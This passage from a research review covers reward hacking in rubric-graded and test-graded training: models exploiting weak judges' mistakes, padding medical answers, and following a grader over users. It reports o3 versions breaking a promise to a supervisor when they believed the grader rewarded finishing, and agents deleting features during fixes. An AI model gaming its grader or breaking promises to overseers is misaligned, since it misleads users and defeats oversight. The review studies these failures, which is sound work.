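R = [Σ wₖgₖ over criteria with wₖ > 0, plus Σ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ) over criteria with wₖ < 0] / Σ |wₖ|.

The first sum gives credit for desirable features that are present, and the second for undesirable features that are absent. Every weight in these rubrics was positive, so the second sum was always zero and the reward was the share of total weight that the answer earned. A rubric could still discourage mistakes through a positively worded criterion, such as "the answer contains no incorrect medical statements."

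A rubric for a question about treatment might give 5 points for naming the right drug, 3 for listing three side effects and 2 for advising the patient to see a doctor. An answer that names the drug and gives the advice earns 7 of the 10 points, a reward of 0.7. If the model adds a paragraph with three correct side effects and two false statements about the dose, the reward rises to 1. The false statements don't lower the reward because no criterion covers them. Training, which compared 16 answers to each question, would therefore favour the longer answer despite its errors.

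### A judge's mistakes and a rubric's omissions

Only a rubric's omissions correspond to the multitask case, so Mahmoud and colleagues had to separate them from the training judge's mistakes. They had three stronger models from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, regrade the answers with the same rubrics. They counted it as a judge's mistake when the training judge credited a criterion that all three models rejected. The three models then compared answers without the rubric, to test whether the answers with higher rubric scores were better.

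The researchers ran the training with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. The weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of verdicts in medicine and 76% in science, while the strong judge agreed on 92% in both.

The model increasingly exploited the weak judge's mistakes as training went on. In medicine, the panel rejected 39% of newly credited criteria at the start of training and 65% by the end. In science, the share rose from 63% to 75%. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes, but both judges made similar kinds, such as crediting claims that an answer only implied or accepting a related concept in place of the required one. Versions of the model with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge about as much, so small size does not explain the result. Wang, Hao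 and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study this fault in isolation by planting known biases in a judge and observing when a model begins to exploit them.

The medical models also answered questions from HealthBench, a separate benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. The weak-judge model's score rose from 21.4 to a peak of 29.3 at step 200 of training, then fell to 27.7 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The weak judge's own scores kept rising, so a developer who relied on them would have had no reason to stop training. The strong-judge model reached 31.9 at step 350 and stayed close to that level.

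Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without it. Under the weak judge, this likelihood stopped rising at about the time the panel's scores peaked. However, HealthBench scores and the panel's scores both depend on rubrics, so they can show when a judge's mistakes overtake real progress on the criteria, but not when the answers as a whole were best.

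### Better with the rubric, worse without it

The strong-judge medical run is the best test of an incomplete rubric, because the judge made relatively few mistakes. On 500 questions, a panel of three models preferred the trained model's answer 85.8% of the time when using the rubric, but preferred the original model's answer 78.4% of the time without it. The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

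| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

A stronger judge prevented much of the damage but could not supply criteria that the rubrics lacked. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points under the weak judge and 0.95 under the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Even in the science run with the strong judge, the trained model won only 37.6% of the comparisons made without a rubric.

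The reversal was milder on HealthBench questions. Excluding ties, the panel preferred the trained model on 68% of questions when judging with the rubric, and the original on 57% when judging without it. Mahmoud and colleagues link the smaller effects to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics. But the rubrics' balance cannot explain why ratings given without a rubric fell less, because the model never trained on HealthBench's rubrics and the judges did not see them when giving those ratings. Length is a more plausible reason, since answers grew to 1.7 times their original length on HealthBench and 2.8 times on the other medical questions.

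The judges' instructions may also have contributed to the result. For comparisons without a rubric, the prompt told them to score an answer with a long list and several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. This rule is sensible for medical advice, but the changes it penalizes closely match those in the trained model's answers. The panel agreed with human experts on individual criteria about as well as experts agree with one another, but the researchers did not compare its overall preferences with those of experts. They also trained only one model per configuration, so they could not tell how much the results would vary between runs.

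*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) repeats the medical experiment with a different model, Qwen3-4B, and three training runs, using rubrics from the same collection. HealthBench's detailed rubrics measured how much each answer covered, and physicians' criteria that were not used in training measured whether it was appropriate for the person asking. The average coverage score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Appropriateness fell well below the original model's level in every run, and again with a model twice the size, so the medical result is unlikely to be due to bad luck in a single run.

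In three further runs, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 steps. Stopping training when coverage peaked would have been much too late to prevent this decline.

Outside medicine the evidence is less consistent. In science, two judges who saw no rubric disagreed about whether training had helped. One preferred the trained model in 262 of 300 comparisons, while the other preferred the original in 151, the trained model in 15 and neither in the rest. The trained answers were more complete but less focused, and the judges seem to have valued those qualities differently. In creative and professional writing, the trained model improved even on general criteria, including relevance and avoiding repetition, so training against a rubric doesn't always make the rest of the work worse.

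### What the rubrics paid for

To look for an explanation in the rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to sort 12,956 criteria by what the judge had to check. Criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that penalise errors, excess or other unwanted content carried 8.6%, and criteria in neither group carried 1.1%. The table shows how often the answers met each kind of criterion before and after the strong-judge medical run.

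| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists several items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Follows a style, such as plain language | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Avoids unwanted content | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
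| Is factually correct | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any medical answer in one sentence. Scores for factual correctness rose slightly, while scores for avoiding unwanted content fell. The rubrics measured both duties but gave them so little weight that a gain elsewhere could easily outweigh a loss on either.

This imbalance is hard to avoid because an expert can list the facts that a good answer about diabetes should contain, but not every way an answer could be false, misleading or irrelevant. Even HealthBench's rubrics, which include explicit penalties, give 76.1% of their weight to inclusion and 22.5% to avoidance. A general criterion such as "is accurate" covers many errors, but the judge then has to find them without the guidance that a criterion about a specific fact provides.

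### Diverted effort or rewarded length

Effort substitution requires a binding limit, and the length limit probably didn't bind for most of the trained model's answers. The model could write up to 2,000 tokens per answer, and its average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778, or roughly 1,400 tokens of English. The ratings still resemble effort substitution, because completeness improved while everything else got worse.

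It is also not clear that the model became less careful about facts. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same question from different stages of training. Answers that met more of the inclusion criteria tended to make more factual claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more false ones (0.20), but the proportion of claims that were false was almost unrelated to the number of these criteria met (−0.01). If the model had been trading accuracy for coverage, that proportion should have risen with coverage.

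The fall in the correctness rating may be consistent with this, because the rating scale counted errors. An answer with one or two false claims was meant to score 5, and one with three or four was meant to score 3. Suppose a model makes 10 claims and 10% are false. If it writes 2.8 times as much with the same error rate, it makes about three false claims instead of one, and its rating falls from 5 to 3. A patient who reads the longer answer still gets more false advice, but the added length alone could explain the extra errors. The evidence is only correlational, and the error rate on HealthBench held steady or rose during training, so some loss of care is still possible.

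Effort substitution explains the neglect of conciseness even less well. A short answer takes less output than a long one, so the model had room to be brief. The rubric rewarded additional material, which makes an answer longer. The duties did not compete in the earlier padding example either.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) provides evidence that rubrics reward length. It explains that longer answers have more chances to meet positive criteria, so OpenAI now adjusts its HealthBench scores for length. The company ran several of its models at different levels of verbosity and settled on a deduction of 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. During the strong-judge medical run, HealthBench answers grew by 1,377 characters, which would mean a deduction of about 8 points at this rate. The model gained 9.6 points. The calculation is rough, since a small model may earn less from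 extra text than OpenAI's models do, and some longer answers are more useful. Even so, length could account for much of the apparent improvement.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests this more directly. Before any training, it edits answers to 300 clinical questions and records how the reward changes on a scale of 0 to 100. Adding relevant but unrequested material raised the reward by 22.7 points, and naming an item from the checklist without discussing it raised it by 7.3. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, less than the 1.1-point change from rewording an answer without altering its meaning. The reward therefore gave a strong incentive to add material and little incentive to keep the main advice. After training, a model replied to "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that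 the answer not bury the referral to a doctor in verbose text.

The same paper argues that length is not the underlying cause. Halving the maximum answer length during training made the trained model's answers 42% shorter, but appropriateness barely changed, at 27.1 compared with 26.0. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the shorter answers still averaged 6,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the original model. It does show that a moderate cut in length is not enough. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), by Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, reports a similar result with a different kind of reward. A length penalty shortened a model's answers, but the model became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions.

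*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead blames adding up separate criteria, which lets a model make up for a missed diagnosis with several easy points. Changing only how the criteria were combined, not their wording, recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. This is evidence that omissions don't explain the whole loss, but most of it remains unexplained. Researchers have also tried other changes, such as removing criteria at random (*Rubric Dropout*, 2026).

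On balance, these runs are better evidence of a badly weighted score than of diverted effort. If accuracy had suffered because the model ran out of tokens, a higher limit might have helped, but a model that earns points for padding would probably use the extra tokens to pad more. Unlike the agent in the library experiment, the medical model received only a question, so a sensible reader would want brevity, but the mandate didn't explicitly require it.

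### Does training change baseline willingness?

The 1991 model treats baseline willingness as fixed, but prolonged reinforcement learning might make an AI agent's good behaviour depend more on what a grader rewards.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this on four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at successive stages of a training run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. A model that seeks its grader's approval behaves identically to one that seeks to help its users whenever the same action serves both goals, so the researchers gave the models false beliefs that put the two goals in conflict.

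The researchers trained one copy of each version of the model on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers saying that graders reward one style of code and users prefer the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If the two copies' code differed in the direction the grader supposedly rewarded, the version had followed the grader's preference over the users'. The researchers repeated the procedure with OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law in place of the users. Across 14 coding tests, later versions followed the grader over all three more than earlier versions did. Their choices between users, leadership and the law changed much less, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to any stated preference.

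Another test, of honesty, required the model to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish the task. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
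|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The grader had more influence on the late version's behaviour than on the early version's. The late version was not simply less honest, because it kept its promise more often than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. In Wang and Huang's model, the grader's greater influence would be an increase in its share of the effective weights.

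If training makes a model's conduct depend more on the grader, the model may do less of the work that no grader checks. Removing the grader afterwards would not restore the model's earlier habits, so a developer who relaxes the reward after heavy training could find little baseline willingness left. The same dependence would make a broader grader more effective, since the model would respond strongly to the added checks.

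Højmark and colleagues did not test this directly. Their grader's criteria were the opposite of what users or developers wanted, whereas a narrow grader does not score the unmeasured duties at all. A model that follows the grader in a conflict might still write good documentation when documentation does not affect the grade. The result also comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks, and the increase was small or uncertain on two of the four main coding tests. No test measured how much ungraded work the models did at each stage of training.

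## Expert review of work that passed automated tests

Software projects routinely check duties that tests don't measure. In a well-run project, a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the code, reads each change before deciding whether to merge it. Reviewing agents' work this way can expose neglect that a test score hides, much as an audit test can show how little of a gain on a school exam carries over. But a reviewer sees only the finished work, which rarely shows why the agent left something undone.

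### Test scores and mergeable changes

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, compared the two standards in its *Research Update* of August 2025. It took 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, 15 of them from a JavaScript library called stdlib. The projects' developers had needed 1.3 hours per task on average. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the same tasks without seeing the developers' tests, and passed them 38% of the time.

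The researchers then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks and judged that none was fit to merge. The table shows how often they found each fault. Linting means checking code automatically for style errors and likely mistakes.

| Fault | Changes that failed the tests (11) | Changes that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
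| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, linting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

In one task, the agent had to write a function that cuts text without splitting an emoji. Its code passed all the human-written tests. But the agent wrote too few tests of its own, fell short on documentation and formatting, and did not use an existing function that would have done part of the work. The reviewer estimated that a person could fix the change in 15 minutes. For the four changes that passed the tests, the average estimate was 26 minutes, about a third of the time a developer had needed to do a whole task.

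Four changes is a very small sample. Even if half of the agent's passing work were mergeable, all four would fail review about 6% of the time. The reviewers were METR's own staff, and both projects have unusually high standards.

The faults were about as common in changes that passed the tests as in those that failed. If the agent had passed tests by skimping on everything else, the passing changes should have had more of these faults. But a task that is easy to code may also be easy to document, which would reduce the faults in passing changes, and the two effects could cancel out.

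METR told the agent to run any linting steps and to include the code it used for testing. The instructions did not mention documentation, although the agent could see how the project documented its other functions. The formatting errors are therefore clearer evidence than the missing documentation that the agent neglected an instruction.

### What maintainers rejected

In March 2026 METR published a larger study with more qualified reviewers. Four maintainers of the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed the tests in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. METR did not tell the maintainers which changes were AI-written. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which made the review more lenient than usual.

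Maintainers can disagree about what is acceptable, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years earlier. They accepted 68% of these. METR then expressed each model's acceptance rate as a share of that figure, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automated score (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points before it. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

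The maintainers rejected changes for three main reasons: the change did not solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Only poor quality clearly involves a duty that the tests left out. The other two reasons suggest that the tests only partly checked whether the code worked, and better tests could catch those faults without changing what the agent was rewarded for.

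The reasons for failure varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more changes that passed without solving the problem. With Claude Opus 4, many changes moved from failing the tests to failing only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

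Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score. One might expect the gap to widen if developers were training models ever harder on tests, but this trend is uncertain. Its standard error is 5.5 points, and the difference shrinks to 4.1, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR includes only models that led the field at their release. In scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than the automated score.

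### Newer models and broader criteria

These results come from models that are now more than a year old. Kadam (2026) notes in *Beyond Passing Tests* that the leading system passed 97% of SWE-bench Verified by September 2026. Several newer benchmarks include a reviewer's standards in the score, using rubrics that experienced engineers write for each task.

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) includes 70 refactoring tasks, in which an agent must reorganise code without changing what it does. Tests can check that the behaviour stays the same, but they are a poor measure of whether the code is better organised. Every model passed the tests on 60–80% of these tasks, but the share of attempts that met all the essential quality criteria was about 15 to 40 percentage points lower. The best system, Claude Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's coding tool, satisfied both the tests and the criteria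 in 49% of attempts.

One task explicitly told the agent to replace an old procedure and delete its code. Opus 4.7 did so, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the new procedure and left the old one in place. Sonnet's code also failed a hidden test in all three attempts. Because Sonnet fell short on both the measured duty and the unmeasured one, this looks more like limited ability than effort shifted from one to the other.

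*SWE Atlas* also provides some evidence of progress. On a subset of its tasks, each Claude Opus release from 4.1 in August 2025 to 4.7 in April 2026 did better than the one before.

*sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent results. Senior engineers wrote 60 tasks, mostly set in private commercial software, and marked some criteria as essential. An attempt passes only if it meets every essential criterion. Of these criteria, 54% concern something other than whether the code works, such as whether the agent checked its work or reported it truthfully. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 52.2% of its attempts, compared with 32.2% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. Thirteen of the 19 models passed fewer than one in five.

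These pass rates are weak evidence about ordinary work, because the engineers built every task around a point where a leading model had failed. The rates also combine attempts with and without working code, so they cannot be compared directly with METR's gap.

Many of the failures also involve duties outside the mandate, because Heiner and colleagues deliberately left the requests incomplete. One user asks the agent to fix a typo in a configuration file, and a good engineer would notice that deploying the correction could replace a load balancer, the component that spreads traffic across servers. Another asks for a way to split charitable donations between organisations. Claude Opus 5.5 built one, and all 267 of its tests passed, but the app already had the feature. The agent had done too much work, and no instruction had told it to look for an existing version.

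### Why a gap does not confirm the theory

Adding a requirement almost always lowers a pass rate. Suppose an agent passes the tests on 60% of its jobs and, independently, writes adequate documentation on 50%. If merging requires both, only 30% of its work is fit to merge. That is 30 points below its test pass rate, even though the agent has not diverted any effort from documentation to tests. Human work also has a gap, as METR's maintainers rejected 32% of the human-written changes, all of which had passed the tests.

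Besides effort substitution, reviews of finished work leave at least three other explanations open.

An agent may leave parts of a large change unfinished, whatever the reward, because it lacks the skill to keep track of all of it. In *SWE Atlas*, success generally fell as the refactoring grew larger, and even the best models overlooked some of the files they needed to edit.

The agent may also not know what the project expects. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, tried to reduce this problem by including each project's guidelines on testing, linting and style in the agent's instructions. Claude Opus 4.8 still scored only 51.8% on the full set of 150 tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. Work scores zero if it fails any criterion the maintainer considers essential, including whether it functions, so a low score does not show that the agent ignored the guidelines.

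Written guidelines cannot cover everything, either. In one FrontierCode task, the agent had to send all warning messages through a new function. The guidelines did not mention messages of more than one line, and for these Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly. Users would see the same text, but the maintainer treated the direct printing as grounds for rejection because a later change to the function would affect only the first line.

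The agent may have had no chance to respond to feedback. A human developer usually revises a change after a maintainer comments on it, but METR's agents had to submit their work without receiving any comments. METR therefore does not claim that the agents were incapable of passing review, and it expects that better instructions could fix many of the faults.

*Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) illustrates how much feedback can matter. Three Claude models had to review and fix five changes that were already correct. Without an automated checker, Claude Haiku 4.5 edited the code unnecessarily in 64% of runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in all of them. Claude Fable 5.1 made needless edits in 20 of its 25 runs and removed the feature altogether in the other five. With access to the checker, which found nothing to fix, the models left the code alone in all 75 runs. The checker gave them information they had lacked,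 with no change to their training.

### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts a different response when an experimenter changes one part of the job. The table uses documentation as the unmeasured duty.

| Explanation | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of skill | Ask for documentation alone, for code that already works | The documentation is still poor |
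| Unknown standards | Supply the project's rules and good examples | The documentation improves |
| No feedback | Return a reviewer's comments and allow a revision | The next draft is better |
| Diverted effort | Train copies of one model for different lengths of time against tests | Documentation gets worse as training on tests increases |

The agent may also have had little willingness to do the unmeasured work even without the tests. An explicit request can reveal an ability that the agent was not using, but improvement after the request does not show that the tests had drawn effort away from that work.

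Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) made such a request in *SlopCodeBench*. Agents built programs in stages, adding to their own earlier code, and hidden tests checked every stage. The ordinary instructions told them only to solve the problem and keep track of the other software their code relied on. An alternative version also listed habits to avoid, such as redundant code and over-engineering. The researchers measured the share of redundant lines and, like Chapados and colleagues, the share of complexity in overgrown functions. The table gives the results with the ordinary instructions first, then with the added list.

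| Model | Complexity in overgrown functions | Redundant lines | Stages that passed every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 64% → 42% | 46% → 31% | 11.2% → 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51% → 28% | 33% → 24% | 10.7% → 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49% → 21% | 32% → 21% | 14.8% → 9.2% |

Across 473 human-written Python projects, the averages were 34% for complexity and 19% for redundancy. With the added list, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 came close to the human average for redundancy and did better on complexity, although the human projects involved different tasks. Most of these two models' untidiness under the ordinary instructions therefore cannot be due to inability. Even with the list, the code usually still got worse as the programs grew. The list also named some of the habits the researchers measured, so the agents may have improved more on these measures than in general.

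Test results fell by an average of 2.4 points, which is what competing duties would produce. For GPT-5.5, the fall was 11 of the 196 stages. But the figures for the ordinary instructions come from each model's best run, which makes any alternative look worse. The cost per stage rose by about 12%, so the agents seem to have met part of the new demand by doing extra work, not only by letting the code become less correct.

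Explicitly asking for better code doesn't always help. When Kadam asked four models for better code in a single call, automatic analysers found more faults than before, while complexity and the ratings of language-model judges barely changed. Orlanski and colleagues' agents did better, perhaps because they had more specific instructions or because they could revise their work before submitting it.

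None of this work varied how much a model was trained against tests, and the Angular library experiment varied only whether agents could run them. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) comes closer by comparing one model, Kimi K2.7 Code, before and after reinforcement learning on 1,700 programming tasks. The reward was the share of hidden checks that an attempt passed, or zero if the attempt broke anything the existing tests covered.

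Training made the model more thorough in the work that the tests measured. On one task with 20 written requirements, the original model put two functions in the wrong place and passed 121 of 137 tests, while the trained model passed all 137. On DeepSWE, a benchmark where agents add features to existing software, the success rate rose from 31.0% to 43.4%, and the median number of steps fell from 150 to 98. The runs may be shorter because the model became more efficient or because it skipped work that no test checks. Mehta and colleagues did not examine documentation or readability, so their results cannot show which explanation is correct.

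*LEGO-RL* (2026) reports a similar change in working habits. Over one training run, the share of attempts in which the agent reread a file it had edited rose from 74% to 98%, and the share in which it ran the test suite rose from 85% to 94%. Both habits help an agent pass tests, so we can infer little from these increases about how it handles duties that the tests don't measure.

A direct test could reuse Mehta and colleagues' design and have maintainers compare attempts by the original and trained models, especially where both pass the tests, without knowing which model wrote which. Each model would also document finished code as a separate task. If the trained model did this as well as the original but wrote less documentation than the original when it also had to write the code, the training would have changed how it divides its effort rather than its ability. Training another copy for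 just as long on a reward that covers documentation would show whether the test-based reward caused the change or whether any training of that length would.

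## Training experiments that weaken or broaden the reward

Several training experiments have varied how strong or broad the reward is, mostly on chat, medical or science questions rather than code. The researchers usually scored the trained models with a second grader that was stronger or broader than the one used in training. A rise in the second grader's score suggests that the answers improved overall, but it doesn't always show which duties improved.

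### Stopping early

The simplest way to weaken a reward is to end training sooner. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer, as the true standard because human ratings are expensive. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimised a language model against the smaller models. As training continued, the smaller models' scores for the language model's answers kept rising, while the large model's scores rose and then fell.

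For reinforcement learning, the true score followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's answers have drifted from the original model's. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The score peaks where log d = α/β − 1. If α is 2 and β is 1, for example, it rises to 2.7 at a drift of 2.7 and falls back to zero at 7.4. A developer who stops at the peak gives up nothing of value, because the later gains exist only in the smaller model's score. But the smaller models' errors were in scoring overall quality, not in leaving out a separate duty.

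*Rubric Dropout* reports the same rise and fall with rubrics. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics and had a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, score its answers to the hardest HealthBench questions every 20 steps. The score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% between steps 400 and 600. In a science run, it fell from 67.5% to about 46%. The training judge's score was still rising in the medical run, so it didn't reveal the decline. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much to use.

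Some signals for when to stop training require fewer resources, such as the reward-hacking detector in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025). Using the detector to decide when to stop training a Llama 2 model gave a result that GPT-4 rated above that of a model trained with a penalty for drift. But neither signal tracks a particular unmeasured duty, and performance on such a duty can decline long before the overall score peaks, as appropriateness did in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*.

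### Penalising drift

A developer can also let training finish but subtract a penalty from the reward for diverging from the original model. If training maximises the average reward minus β times this divergence, each behaviour's new frequency is its original frequency multiplied by exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the frequencies add up to 1.

In the earlier example, the coding agent's attempts pass 40% of the time with documentation and 50% of the time with extra debugging, and the two kinds are equally common at the start.

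| Penalty weight β | Attempts with documentation | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45% | 45.5% |
| 0.15 | 34% | 46.6% |
| 0.05 | 12% | 48.8% |
| 0 | 0% | 50.0% |

In the earlier calculation, a penalty weight of 0.15 gives the same result as stopping after three rounds. Gao and colleagues similarly found that the true score depended only on how far the model had drifted, whatever the size of the penalty, so the penalty worked like early stopping. They cautioned that this might depend on their training settings.

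The table also shows that keeping documentation in a third of attempts lowers the pass rate by 3.4 points. No penalty can raise the documentation rate above the original model's 50%.

The loss in performance can be much larger if the original model is poor at the measured duty. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a very small network to multiply single digits, starting from 44% accuracy. In one condition, a stronger drift penalty cut the trained network's accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The 1991 model predicts this loss when a principal weakens the reward of an agent who does little without it.

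In Li and colleagues' main experiment, the grader accepted certain wrong answers as well as the right ones. In theory, a drift penalty leaves the relative odds of two equally rewarded answers unchanged. In real training, the odds shift because all problems share the same weights. When the grader accepted each wrong answer on only one of the 64 problems, such answers fell from 13% of rewarded answers to 2.5%, because training on the other problems discouraged them. When it accepted the same wrong answer on every problem, the share ended at 16%, though this varied widely between runs. A grader that ignores documentation on every task resembles the second case, because no other task would discourage leaving it out. But the experiment did not test omitted work.

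Results with larger models are mixed. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that making a penalty ten times as strong lowered a 2-billion-parameter model's training score but improved its answers according to an outside judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that adding a penalty did not prevent their models from exploiting the judge.

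### Capping the reward

Fu and colleagues also tried limiting the reward itself. A hard ceiling, which gives no credit for scores above a fixed level, helped in much the same way as the stronger penalty. Their preferred method instead makes the reward flatten out gradually:

reward = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score − reference score))).

The reference score is the score of the original model's answer to the same question. Raising an answer's score from the reference score to one point above it increases the reward by 0.23, while raising it from four points above to five adds only 0.01. The incentive to raise the score is therefore about 20 times weaker at higher scores, which are more likely to reflect flaws in the reward model.

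Holmström's salesperson would respond to a ceiling by delaying sales until the next month. In this kind of training, a language model can't do that, because each answer receives its own score and nothing carries over to the next.

The table compares models after one pass through the training data. The win rate, adjusted for length, is how often DeepSeek-V3, acting as judge, preferred a model's answers to the original model's.

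| Reward | Win rate | Average length of answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 50.0% | 899 |
| Unlimited | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Clipped to a moving range | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| Flattening | 70.8% | 1,207 |

The clipped reward also had a limit, but its range moved with the average score during training, and a limit that keeps rising with the scores doesn't help.

Flattening the reward did little harm, because the unlimited reward had ruined the answers. It also did little to improve the best model reached at any point in training. Its main benefit was that the choice of when to stop training mattered less. A Qwen3 model showed no collapse even with an unlimited reward, and the benefit was smaller under the group-based algorithm that most of the rubric experiments use. Fu and colleagues attribute the smaller benefit to that algorithm's lack of a separate value network, which large rewards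 can destabilise. Another possible reason is that the algorithm divides rewards by their spread, which enlarges the differences that flattening had shrunk.

These experiments show that weakening a flawed reward can improve answers overall, but none of them scored an unmeasured duty separately. The improvement could reflect renewed effort on neglected duties, less exploitation of the reward model's mistakes, or both.

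### Rewarding a random part of the rubric

*Rubric Dropout* makes the reward less predictable instead of weaker. At each training step, the method removes a random share of a rubric's criteria, keeps at least three, and calculates the reward from the rest. It scores all 16 answers to a question on the same criteria, so they remain comparable.

The average effect of each criterion stays the same after rescaling, so any benefit must come from the added noise. Suppose one answer gets a 4-point lead from a single criterion, while another gets the same lead from four criteria worth 1 point each. If half the criteria disappear at random, both leads average 2 points before rescaling. The first lead is either 4 or 0, with a standard deviation of 2, while the second has a standard deviation of 1. Training may therefore reinforce broadly better answers more steadily than answers that exploit one criterion.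 The researchers present this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

The two measures of reward hacking were the gap between the two judges' scores and the share of criteria that the training judge credited but the stronger judge rejected. The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter model as percentages, with the gap in percentage points.

| Subject and share removed | Peak outside score | Outside score, steps 400–600 | Gap between judges | Training reward on the full rubric |
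|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, none | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.3 | 98.0 |
| Medicine, 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 38.7 | 97.8 |
| Medicine, 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 38.4 | 97.6 |
| Science, none | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.2 | 94.8 |
| Science, 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 | 29.9 | 96.3 |
| Science, 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 | 95.7 |

Several results are evidence against the explanation that noise only slowed training and so postponed the decline. The last column shows that the models learned to satisfy the full rubric almost equally well. All three science runs also peaked near step 200, and the advantage of dropout persisted when the researchers extended training to two passes through the data. The researchers also compared models at points where the training judge was over-crediting equally often. At 40% over-crediting in medicine, for instance, the outside score was 31.3% with half the criteria removed and 28.5% with none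 removed.

The peak scores with and without dropout are close, so a developer who could stop training at the peak would gain little from dropout. The medical gains are also small compared with the variation between runs. For a 4-billion-parameter model, removing half the criteria gave a score late in training of 26.2% in one run and 23.1% in another, against 23.2% without dropout. Almost every other setting had only one run. The science gain of 7 points is more convincing, but a gain of 1 or 2 points could be due to chance.

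Some of the improvement was in work that had been neglected under the ordinary reward. With half the medical criteria removed, answers met 44% of the outside criteria on awareness of the patient's context, compared with 31% under the full rubric. The share of communication criteria met hardly changed. In science, the share of criteria met on comparing alternatives rose from 42% to 56%.

Dropout still cannot train a model to perform a duty that has no criterion in the rubric, because that duty is never selected. Unlike an agent who hedges against an unknown pay formula, a model in training is not shown the rubric or the criteria selected from it.

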